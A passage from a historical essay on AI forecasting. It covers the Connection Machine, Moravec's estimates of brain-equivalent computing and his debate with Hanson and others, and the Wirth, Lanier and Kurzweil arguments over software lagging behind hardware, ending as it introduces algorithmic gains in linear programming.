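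The CM-1 had up to 65,536 processors, each handling one bit at a time and all carrying out the same instruction together. The Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine* describes their wiring as a 12-dimensional hypercube. The processors sat on 4,096 chips, each linked directly to 12 others, so a message could reach any chip in at most 12 steps. In a flat grid of 64 by 64 chips, a message between opposite corners would need 126 steps. Hillis had written in 1981 that nobody could build such a hypercube, because "it would have been all wires". He had overestimated how tightly space limits the wiring of a machine this size, but he was right that designers have to choose between long wires and slow messages.

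Few AI laboratories could afford a CM-1, and hardly anyone else wanted one because it could not run Fortran, the standard language of scientific computing, and had no hardware for arithmetic on real numbers. Taubes reports that the company sold seven, most with DARPA subsidies. The next model, the CM-2, fixed both problems. *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* (1987) said that users could program it in familiar languages, but in practice they had to learn new techniques. The head of the company's AI group said that many early customers did most of their computing on the added arithmetic chips and ignored the one-bit processors.

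Thinking Machines made its first profit in 1989, $700,000 on revenue of $45 million. It depended heavily on DARPA, which by 1991 had spent $55 million subsidising the sale of about 24 machines. That was a fifth of all the company's revenue until then. The government ended the subsidies after the *Wall Street Journal* exposed them. The company lost $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994. Its last model, the CM-5, used standard workstation processors.

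Hillis had expected a computer organised like a brain to do the kinds of things brains do. Goertzel (2001) points out in *Danny Hillis, Pragmatic Visionary* that this makes parallel processing almost all that intelligence requires, whereas other AI researchers think that particular algorithms matter more. The company never produced a thinking program, but its researchers had never made a coordinated attempt to write one. They worked on fluid flow, genetics, financial data and many other subjects as well as AI. The company's history therefore shows that parallel hardware does not produce intelligence by itself, though few people had claimed that it would, and is weaker evidence about what a determined effort would have achieved.

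### Moravec's test on the CM-2

Moravec had blamed AI's slow progress on a shortage of computing power. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Hanson asked how that could be right if some AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990. Moravec replied that these machines had given them much less usable power than their size suggested, and described his own attempt to use one.

During a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992, Moravec tried to run a robot program on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors, a sixteenth of the full number. The program built a map of the robot's surroundings by combining evidence from its sensors. It kept the sensor evidence in one grid and the map in another, and repeatedly had to line them up in different ways. Each new alignment meant moving data between processors, which delayed the arithmetic. Moravec tried about half a dozen arrangements and never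 got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop workstation, a Sun Sparc-2.

Two workstations would therefore have done as well, and Moravec noted that they would have been cheaper and easier to program. 40 MIPS spread over 4,096 processors is only about 10,000 useful instructions a second for each processor. Faster processors would not have helped much. Suppose one update of the map takes 1 millisecond of arithmetic and 9 milliseconds of moving data. Infinitely fast processors would cut the update from 10 milliseconds to 9, so usable capacity would rise by only about 11 per cent.

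A forecaster who counts transistors or processors is estimating raw capacity, but how much of it a program can use depends partly on software, because someone has to find a way to fit the program to the machine. The test also supports Hillis's point about distance, since communication between processors slowed the program on a machine Hillis had designed. But the test covered only one program, which suited the CM-2 badly. The machine was very good at problems that fit a single regular grid, such as simulating how a material bends under load. Moravec said that other AI users had the same trouble and that their laboratories' CM-2s got very little use, but he gave no figures.

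He thought special hardware for AI usually failed because it arrived too late. Robotics groups took about five years to get a special vision computer and its compilers working, and by then general-purpose computers offered the same power for less. In the same exchange he equated a hundredfold increase in computing power with about seven years of ordinary progress. At that rate, general-purpose computers improve about 27-fold in five years, so a special machine would have to offer 27 times as much power for the same money when its designers began work just to match them when it was finished. Research ideas that needed unusual hardware faced the same handicap, which Sara Hooker later described in "The Hardware Lottery".

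Some special hardware did clear that hurdle. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the exchange with Hanson and Moravec, cited the chess computer Deep Blue, which combined a general-purpose parallel computer with 256 special circuits for evaluating chess positions. Moravec agreed and gave another example, the graphics hardware then appearing in ordinary computers. Graphics chips had a large market outside AI to pay for their development, while Thinking Machines had depended on one government agency.

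## Moravec's forecast of brain-equivalent computers, 1988–1998

In 1976 Moravec hoped that a million dollars would buy enough computing power for AI within ten years. By the mid-1980s, he later recalled, even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely. He then forecast when an ordinary, cheap computer would match the brain, first in *Mind Children* (1988) and again ten years later.

### From the retina to the whole brain

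Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, as he had in 1976. Each of the optic nerve's million fibres reports edges or movements in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

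Moravec put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

The ratio is approximate. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and a patch of exactly that size would fit into the brain 30,000 times. A bigger doubt is whether the retina is typical of the brain. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called generalising from it "a risky extrapolation". He justified doing so in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) on the grounds that neurons elsewhere seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system, although most of the brain remains mysterious.

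The method starts from what the retina achieves, so it doesn't require knowing how a neuron works. When one commentator suggested that structures inside neurons might also compute, Moravec could reply that his figure already included their contribution, unless the retina did something nobody had noticed. But the figure allows each neuron only about 1,000 instructions a second, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind very efficient programs that would reproduce the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons, so his hardware estimate assumes that someone will write them.

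Moravec used computer chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. A program on an ordinary computer spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue's chess circuits were equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the close match as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were worth 10 billion MIPS, the match would imply an efficiency of about one part in 3,300, which is almost as plausible.

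### Why the estimates differ

Moravec's 1998 figure was his third. He said he reached the first, in the 1970s, by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. For the second, in *Mind Children*, he used the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons. In 1998 he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

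| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching operations | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between groups of neurons in the cortex | 10<sup>16</sup> |

In 1998, Moravec put the number of neurons at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Multiplying the retina's billion operations a second by that ratio of 1,000 gives 10<sup>12</sup> for the brain, so on these numbers, neuron counts alone do not account for his 1988 figure.

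Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, made the same comparison. His numbers imply that Moravec's figure is too large, though he concluded that it might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. He objected that volume is a poor guide because retina and cortex have different structures, so he counted neurons instead. He gave the brain 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> neurons, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. At 1,000 MIPS per retina, that comes to 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is 10 to 100 times less than Moravec's 100 million.

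Sandberg's other calculation gave a higher figure. He divided the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100 neurons and rounded the result to 10<sup>8</sup> columns. If each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are 10<sup>14</sup> links. With 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10<sup>16</sup> instructions a second, or 10<sup>10</sup> MIPS. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, using the unrounded 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> columns would have made the answer nine times as large.

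Moravec defended his use of volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of a body's resources as one neuron of twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximise computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of neurons. He granted that his estimate from the retina might be too high or too low. Because vision is so important, evolution may have perfected the retina more than other tissue, in which case he had overestimated the brain. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent, and tissue without that restriction may compute more. He rejected Sandberg's count of signals because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful computation. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to his own estimate of the 1970s.

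### From the estimate to a date

Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 had bought since 1900. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS and would have to become about a million times as fast to match the brain. Those 20 doublings would take 20 years at the late-1990s pace, 30 at the 1980s pace and 40 at the postwar pace. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would be fast enough in the 2020s.

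Moravec's forecast date hardly changed between 1988 and 1998. In *Mind Children*, he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach the necessary power before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. His estimate of the brain's computing power later rose tenfold, but the price of computing also fell faster than he had expected.

Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought a machine with human abilities would make economic sense only if it cost less than a human. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but they cost tens of millions of dollars and physicists needed them. A commentator named David Villa asked why someone shouldn't spend $20 million or $40 million to show that machine intelligence was possible. Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions and that few people expected such a project to pay off. He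 preferred to wait, since computing power grew exponentially with time but only in proportion to money. His date therefore depends on chips getting better and does not allow for a large rise in AI spending.

Some chip engineers doubted the trend. According to Moravec, experienced engineers wrote many articles in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, explaining why progress would soon end. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, at around 0.1 micrometres. He thought that engineers who were perfecting the established process paid little attention to alternatives in research laboratories. If he was right, close knowledge of hardware made some engineers more cautious about its progress than outsiders who extrapolated the trend.

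Moravec was less consistent about when intelligence would follow. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected robots to reason like people between 2030 and 2040. In his reply to Villa, he spoke of working "towards AI around 2020". His *Rise of the Robots* says that by 2050, robots with computers of 100 trillion instructions a second will start to rival human intelligence. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) includes an imaginary dialogue in which the Moravec of 1988 projects "strong AI" for about 2010. But the book gave that date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer, which is a forecast about hardware.

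### What $1,000 bought in 2025 and 2026

Moravec's forecast for supercomputers came true early. He noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had that year linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, the target he set in 1988.

For $1,000, the best buy is a graphics card, a board of chips that performs the same operation on many numbers at once. The RTX 5080 appeared in 2025 at that price. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080*, it has 10,752 cores running at up to 2.62 billion cycles a second. If each core does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, its peak speed is

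10,752 × 2.62 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 ≈ 5.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s,

a little over half of Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup>. For the shorter number formats common in AI, the maker claims 1,801 trillion operations a second, 18 times his target. Instructions and FLOP are different units, and few programs reach the peak. Even so, Moravec was right to within a factor of about 20 either way after predicting a millionfold increase.

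A card is only part of a computer, and a memory shortage made cards more expensive in 2026. TweakTown's *Higher-end GPU pain is very real* (2026) lists $1,260 as the lowest price for an RTX 5080, and Gizmodo later found it selling for at least $500 above its launch price. The next model down, the RTX 5070 Ti, cost $1,000 in the United States by February 2026, up from $730 three months earlier (TechSpot, 2026). But American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so if Moravec's $1,000 is read as 1998 dollars, it still covers the RTX 5080 and leaves some money for the rest of the machine.

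Memory has fallen much further behind. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte. That makes 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS, and he observed that computers had kept roughly this ratio throughout their history. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about a six-thousandth of his figure for the brain. He wrote that machines with too little memory for their speed seem fast but can run only small programs.

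Moravec's target looks reasonable beside a later, much longer investigation. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. His preferred method starts from the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each receiving a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, and he judged that computing when neurons fire would take a similar amount. Copying a brain in detail would take far more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

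Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> and Sandberg's 10<sup>16</sup> both lie within Carlsmith's range, though the range is wide enough to include many wrong estimates. Carlsmith's report supports Moravec's number more than it supports his method of scaling up from the retina. Carlsmith put less weight on that method because it is unclear how much computation reproduces everything the retina does, and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

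If the true figure is 10<sup>15</sup>, Moravec's target was too low by a factor of ten, and computers would need another 3.3 doublings to reach it. That would delay the date by little more than three years at the pace he saw in the late 1990s, but by about eight years at the rate Epoch AI reports for AI chips, which is one doubling every two and a half years.

A computer that can run a program may be far too weak to train it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. Moravec foresaw part of this, expecting manufacturers to train robots on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers and then copy the results into every robot. But the date he gave was for the cheap machine that runs the finished program.

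### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many AI researchers dismissed Moravec's dates because fifty years of faster computers had produced so little intelligence. He replied that general computing power had grown 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an AI program had stayed at about 1 MIPS.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, explained that AI groups used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. Budgets per machine fell as fast as the price of computing, so AI groups got more machines rather than faster ones. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer delivered 1 MIPS and there was no reason to buy anything cheaper, so speed began to rise, reaching about 500 MIPS by 1998.

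Moravec thought the results since 1990 supported him. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that picked objects out of a jumble took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so they would take a few seconds at 10,000 MIPS. McCarthy had objected in 1976 that a program which lacks only speed should already work, only slowly, and by 1998 Moravec could name some programs that did.

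Faster machines also changed how people made software. Around 1990, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best learned everything that way. The extra hardware made up for some of the missing software, because the computer could adjust more settings than any programmer had time for.

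Moravec compared chess with other AI research. Computer companies lent their best machines for chess because the game was prestigious, and chess programs improved steadily for forty years while most of AI was stuck at 1 MIPS. He attributed the improvement to a handful of good ideas, but above all to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

The standstill is unlikely to have affected every project. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the total computation used to train well-known systems. For 19 systems from 1952 to 2010, it doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. At that rate it would have grown about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. On a machine that stayed at 1 MIPS, a one-minute training run would have had to grow to about 12 weeks. Longer runs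 may explain some of the growth, and 19 systems are few for a trend that also covers twenty years after the supposed standstill. The builders of systems that became famous may also have had better computers than their colleagues, so the typical researcher could still have been stuck at 1 MIPS.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson asked whether progress in AI depends on the fastest computer available to anyone in the field or on the typical researcher's computer. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec had to show that its speed had also stood still. If it depends on the typical one, the field could progress faster by concentrating its machines among a few researchers.

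Moravec answered that AI never had enough money for a supercomputer, even if all its groups had pooled their funds. Weapons laboratories and codebreakers had nearly all the supercomputers. He calculated that taking the equipment from 99 per cent of AI sites and giving it to the rest would make each remaining researcher's computer 100 times as powerful, a gain of about seven years, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, progress should still speed up. A tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would give each one ten times as much. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but maintained that "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

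Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought speed limited progress in them. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program had. If they were right, the examples show that faster computers help where speed is the limit, but not that they help in the rest of AI.

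Moravec replied that human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed. Hanson asked whether AI would acquire that knowledge as fast as hardware improved. Moravec did not answer directly. He wrote that larger systems would require much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had attempted, and that he hoped a commercial robot industry would do it. This gives up much of his claim, because the growth of such an industry depends on demand for robots as well as on computing power.

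Moravec had given a better reply in 1991. He noted that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it contained no information about people, diseases or bicycles. But he added that a program full of everyday facts would overwhelm the computers of the time, since each new fact can interact with all the others. A field can therefore lack both knowledge and speed. His 1998 paper also describes Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that was trained to detect words using hundreds of hours of recordings, so computing power replaced work that programmers would otherwise have done. Someone still had to collect the recordings, and speech recognition is one of the fields on Hanson's list.

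Włodzisław Duch, who ran a computational intelligence laboratory in Poland, joined the exchange with Hanson in April 1998. He was surprised that Moravec emphasized speed so much after the Fifth Generation project had promised so many logical inferences per second and achieved so little. He wrote that speed and the proper structure were both necessary. Researchers still did not know how to represent complex knowledge, time and space, or how to build a large enough store of common sense. Chess was relatively simple because searching through possible moves works well, but Go was much harder, and everyday thinking was harder still.

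Moravec asked in return whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, while he estimated the gap between AI's computers and the human brain at a factor of a hundred million. This comparison supports the claim that scale matters, which Duch had accepted, but not the claim that the right structure will follow. Moravec based that second claim on evolution, which had reached human intelligence by small steps, each useful in itself. He argued that engineers could do the same and look at the biological answers when they got stuck. He estimated that evolution had needed at most 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments, including the failures, but did not say how many trials engineers would need or how much computing power each would take.

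### Firing researchers to buy computers

A few days after Hanson's questions, Moravec tried to express his view in a simple model. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a computer with full support. The field starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer, so it spends $200 million a year. AI needs 10<sup>8</sup> MIPS. The price of computing power halves every year, so the standard computer reaches that level in about year 20.

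Moravec then imagined firing some of the researchers and sharing their computer budgets among the rest. Doubling a researcher's computer budget buys twice the computing power, which saves one year. He left the fired researchers' salaries unspent, and the gains are larger if those also go to computers. With 125 remaining researchers, for example, salaries take $12.5 million and leave $187.5 million for computers. That is $1.5 million each, 15 times the original amount, or 3.9 doublings.

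| Researchers | Power per researcher, Moravec's version | Year of AI, Moravec's version | Power per researcher if salaries also buy computers | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 | 1× | 0 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 | 3× | 1.6 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 | 15× | 3.9 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 | 199× | 7.6 |

Even on the more generous calculation, firing 99 per cent of the field brings AI forward by less than eight years. The ten researchers who remain would also have to produce about 140 times as much per year of work, because they would put in only 140 years of work by year 14, while a thousand researchers would put in 20,000 by year 20. Moravec did not believe that ten people could do this, because many contributions depend on luck and, he wrote, "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

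His arithmetic does not include that belief. In his model, AI arrives as soon as computers are fast enough, provided that researchers have finished the software by then, but the model does not estimate when they will finish. Because Moravec assumed that hardware was the limiting factor, his model cannot be evidence that it was.

Hanson called it the start of a model. To complete it, Moravec would have to specify how many trials AI needs, what each one costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. Hanson wrote that an economic "production function", a formula giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and computing power, would be better still. One could then work out the best research plan from that formula, the number of trials needed, and the expected improvement in hardware.

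The best split between salaries and computers depends heavily on the formula. If the rate of successful trials is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the square root of their total computing power, the best use of a year's $200 million is to spend half on salaries and half on computers. That is Moravec's starting point, and firing anyone slows the work. If the exponents are instead 0.1 for researchers and 0.9 for computing power, only a tenth of the money should go to salaries, enough for 200 people. Neither man had data that could decide between such formulas, although economists have since tried to estimate them for AI research. Hanson pointed out the odd implication that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop AI research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

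## The claim that hardware has outrun software, and its tests, 1995–2021

Moravec's model assumes that researchers will have finished the software by the time computers are fast enough. From the mid-1990s, some computer scientists complained that software was falling further behind hardware every year, which would make that assumption optimistic. They mostly meant ordinary programs, such as text editors and operating systems, and several of the replies were about something else.

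### Wirth's plea for lean software

Niklaus Wirth, who designed programming languages at ETH Zurich, thought that programs had grown much faster than their usefulness. In *A Plea for Lean Software*, Wirth (1995) recalled that around 1970 a text editor could fit in 8,000 bytes of memory. The editors of 1995 needed 100 times as much, although they were still used to insert, delete and move text. Intel's main family of processors became 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, and Wirth believed that bulky programs had used up most of the gain.

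Wirth credited Reiser with the rule that "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." Programmers now usually call it Wirth's law. Wirth offered it with some humour and admitted that nobody can prove or refute such a general rule, but a more precise version is testable. The time a user waits is the number of instructions a task needs, divided by the number the machine carries out each second. If a machine becomes 335 times as fast and the program needs 335 times as many instructions, the wait stays the same. Under Reiser's rule, the number of instructions grows faster than the machine's speed, so the same task should take longer on each new computer.

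Wirth gave no such timings. His figures for programs measure memory. A program that takes up 100 times as much memory doesn't necessarily carry out 100 times as many instructions, because a user may never use most of its features.

Wirth blamed software companies for adding almost every feature customers asked for and putting them all into one large program. The first product on the market usually beat a better one released later, so designers had no time to simplify, and faster hardware hid the result. He said hardware gets cheaper more steadily than software because chip makers had gained more from better ways of copying a design than from better designs. Copying a program already costs almost nothing, so programs can improve only through better design, which is slow and expensive.

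To show that programs could be much smaller, Wirth and his colleague Jürg Gutknecht wrote a complete system for workstations, called Oberon, between 1986 and 1989. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. The basic system had no icons or pictures and offered less than commercial systems did. Still, two people wrote it in three years, which supports Wirth's view that programmers knew how to write lean software but were in too much of a hurry. McCarthy's complaint about AI was more serious, because he thought nobody knew how to write the program.

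### Lanier's three mechanisms

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist best known for his work on virtual reality, used the complaint to argue against forecasts of machine intelligence. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked the belief that computers would overwhelm humanity around 2020 because chips were improving so quickly. He attributed versions of this belief to Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Lanier argued that somebody would first have to write the software, and he saw no evidence that people could. He called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that programmers did not write much better software as computers got much faster.

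His main example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. In about 1990 the indexing took an hour. Ten years later his laptop was far faster and had a far larger disk, but he had to leave the program running overnight. He gave three main reasons why this happens.

The first is that the work often grows faster than the problem. Suppose a laptop's disk holds 100 times as many files as before and its processor is 100 times as fast. A one-hour job still takes an hour if the work is proportional to the number of files, but it takes 100 hours if the program compares every file with every other, because the work grows 10,000-fold. Lanier thought that few of the most important algorithms escape this problem entirely, but some come close. A good sorting method needs work proportional to n log n for n items, so if the number of items grew from 1 million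 to 100 million, a one-hour job would take an hour and twenty minutes on the faster processor.

The second reason is that the parts of a computer improve at different rates. Lanier said that disks had grown faster than the connections that carry data to and from them. If a disk holds 100 times as much and its connection is only ten times as fast, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long, so a job that took an hour would take all night, however good the processor and the program are.

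Lanier called the third reason brittleness, meaning that software "breaks before it bends". A small mismatch can stop a program completely, and large programs contain a lot of old code written for other purposes. If any two components may conflict, 10 components have 45 possible conflicts and 100 have 4,950. Planning ahead would spare later programmers much of this trouble, but it takes time, and companies rush to release new versions when a new generation of processors arrives.

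The indexing example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lanier did not say how much text each laptop held. If the newer one held 100 times as much and took ten times as long, it indexed ten times as much text an hour. In addition, slow disk connections are a hardware problem. The example does show that a faster processor may bring a user little benefit, as Moravec had found on the Connection Machine.

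Lanier expected his opponents to answer that programs would improve themselves. Some of his colleagues hoped that a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections, might grow until it could rewrite its own operating system. He replied that in every known example, the parts of a system that can change quickly cannot change very much. His example was germs, which soon become resistant to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He left open whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because all large programs are. He wrote that this was the most important question about the future of mankind if forecasts like Moravec's had any credibility.

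### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's term for how people absorbed in current difficulties underestimate long-run progress. His example was the human genome. In 1985, he wrote, biochemists had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it, so a plan to finish in 15 years seemed absurd to them. But if the pace doubles every year, the work is complete in the fourteenth year. The example suits a task whose size is known in advance, but nobody could say in 2001 what fraction of an intelligent program already existed.

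Kurzweil told Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs respond slowly because users keep demanding new functions, so software always stays close to the limit of what the hardware can do. If users were willing to do without new functions, he said, faster computers would soon remove the delays. Wirth had said much the same about features, but he and Kurzweil disagreed about whether the features were worth having.

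Kurzweil accepted that programmers were improving more slowly than processors. He estimated that their productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every year. As evidence, he said that three or four people on his teams now did in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. If four people took three months and twelve had taken a year, the work fell from twelve person-years to one. That is 3.6 doublings of productivity in 25 years, or one every seven years, which is close to his estimate. However, this evidence is his own recollection of projects he chose.

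On Kurzweil's figures, twelve years would make programmers four times as productive, while processors would deliver about 4,000 times as much computing for the same money. Lanier could have accepted those numbers without changing his argument. Kurzweil answered that programmers' productivity was still growing exponentially, even if it took six years to double, and that people would not have to write intelligence line by line. They could copy its methods from the brain, and he expected detailed models of all the brain's regions within thirty years. He also relied on methods such as neural networks, in which complex behaviour develops from a fairly simple program.

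Kurzweil argued that the starting program could be small because the human genome, with its repetitions removed, holds only about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. Turing had also hoped for this when he proposed a small program that would learn like a child. But a program's length is a poor guide to how long it will take to find. Someone who does not know the few digits that open a combination lock may need thousands of attempts.

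Kurzweil also compared two speech-recognition products to show how much software had improved.

| | 1985 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Training by the user | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| Continuous speech | No | Yes |

Kurzweil's comparison mixes better software with faster computers. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, the rate Moravec gave for the 1980s, it grew about 1,600-fold between 1985 and 2001. The later program could therefore test far more possible words in the same time on a computer of the same price. Separating the two effects would require running the later program on a 1985 computer, or the earlier program on a 2001 computer, and Kurzweil reported no such test. The lower price may also reflect competition, which can make a program much cheaper without any technical progress.

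### Continuous dictation

Speech recognition is a useful test because people in the business made a checkable forecast about hardware. In 1989, Kurzweil and Janet Baker, who ran competing speech-recognition companies, both told the journalist Simson Garfinkel that a commercial system for continuous speech needed only computers ten times as fast. By the time Garfinkel (1996) returned to the subject in the *Boston Globe*, computers had become that fast, but there was still no such system, and users had to pause briefly between words.

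The method was already about twenty years old. *Enter the Dragon* (Garfinkel, 1998) describes how Janet Baker and her husband Jim developed it in the early 1970s. Many AI researchers then believed that a computer needed some grammar and some information about what the speaker was likely to mean in order to recognise a sentence. The Bakers' program had neither. It scored each possible sequence of words by how well it matched the sound and how often those words follow one another in English, then picked the sequence with the best score.

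Later in the 1970s, they built a version at IBM that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It took about an hour per sentence, which is about 900 times too slow for live dictation if a sentence takes four seconds to say. But it worked, so it met McCarthy's test for a program that lacks only speed.

Towards the end of 1993 the Bakers worked out from trends in processor speed and memory that the best desktop computers could handle continuous speech within a few years. They sold a quarter of their company, Dragon Systems, to a disk manufacturer to pay for more staff, and within a year they had more than 50 scientists and software engineers. Dragon NaturallySpeaking went on sale in June 1997, though much of the industry had not expected such a product before 2000. IBM followed in August with ViaVoice, at $99. The price of Dragon's program fell from about $700 to less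 than $100 by the autumn of 1998, so competition alone can account for a sevenfold drop.

The 1989 forecast was nearly right about speed. If computers became ten times as fast in seven years, as Garfinkel said, they were about 14 times as fast after eight, when the product appeared. A doubling every 18 months would make them 40 times as fast. But the forecast left out several years of software work, including a good deal that had little to do with recognising speech, such as making the program run reliably under Windows, which Dragon's chief designer found buggy and badly documented.

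Faster hardware cannot explain the whole improvement since the 1970s either. Computing power per dollar, doubling every two years, grows a thousandfold in twenty years. That would have been enough to run the old IBM program at the speed of speech on a machine that cost as much as a mainframe. But Dragon's customers used personal computers that cost less than $2,000, and the vocabulary had grown from 1,000 words to 230,000. The methods must also have become much more efficient.

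Specialists disagreed about this at the time. At a National Academy of Sciences colloquium in early 1993, John Makhoul and Richard Schwartz said that better models, better algorithms and faster computers had made it possible to recognise continuous speech on ordinary workstations. The critic who introduced their session replied in *Speech Recognition Technology* that such programs ran quickly on cheap machines only because of advances in microelectronics, which owed almost nothing to speech research. He thought the field should have been extracting meaning instead of transcribing sounds, and he expected human-level performance to take 40 to 50 years. A dictation product was only four years away, but he was pessimistic about the software because he judged the field by its progress towards conversation.

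### Three kinds of software progress

Wirth, Lanier and Kurzweil used "software" to mean at least three things that can improve separately. Programmer productivity is how much working software a person can write in a given time. The speed of everyday programs is how long users wait for an ordinary task to finish. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed result.

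A single decision can affect programmer productivity, program speed and algorithmic efficiency differently. A programmer who switches from writing machine instructions by hand to a more convenient language may finish in a fifth of the time but produce a program that runs ten times more slowly, with the same algorithm. If computers have meanwhile become 100 times as fast, her users still get their results ten times sooner than before. So some of the slowness Wirth complained about came from sensibly using more cheap computing to save expensive labour.

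Forecasts of machine intelligence depend on programmers' productivity if people have to write the intelligent program by hand, and on algorithmic efficiency because it determines how much hardware the program will need. They depend very little on how quickly everyday software, such as a word processor, starts. Algorithmic efficiency is the easiest of the three to measure, since researchers can run an old method and a new one on the same machine.

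### From 82 years to one minute

In December 2010, President Obama's council of science advisers reported that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Their main example came from Martin Grötschel, a Berlin mathematician who specialised in optimisation, and concerned linear programming. This method finds the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when all costs and limits are proportional to the quantities involved.

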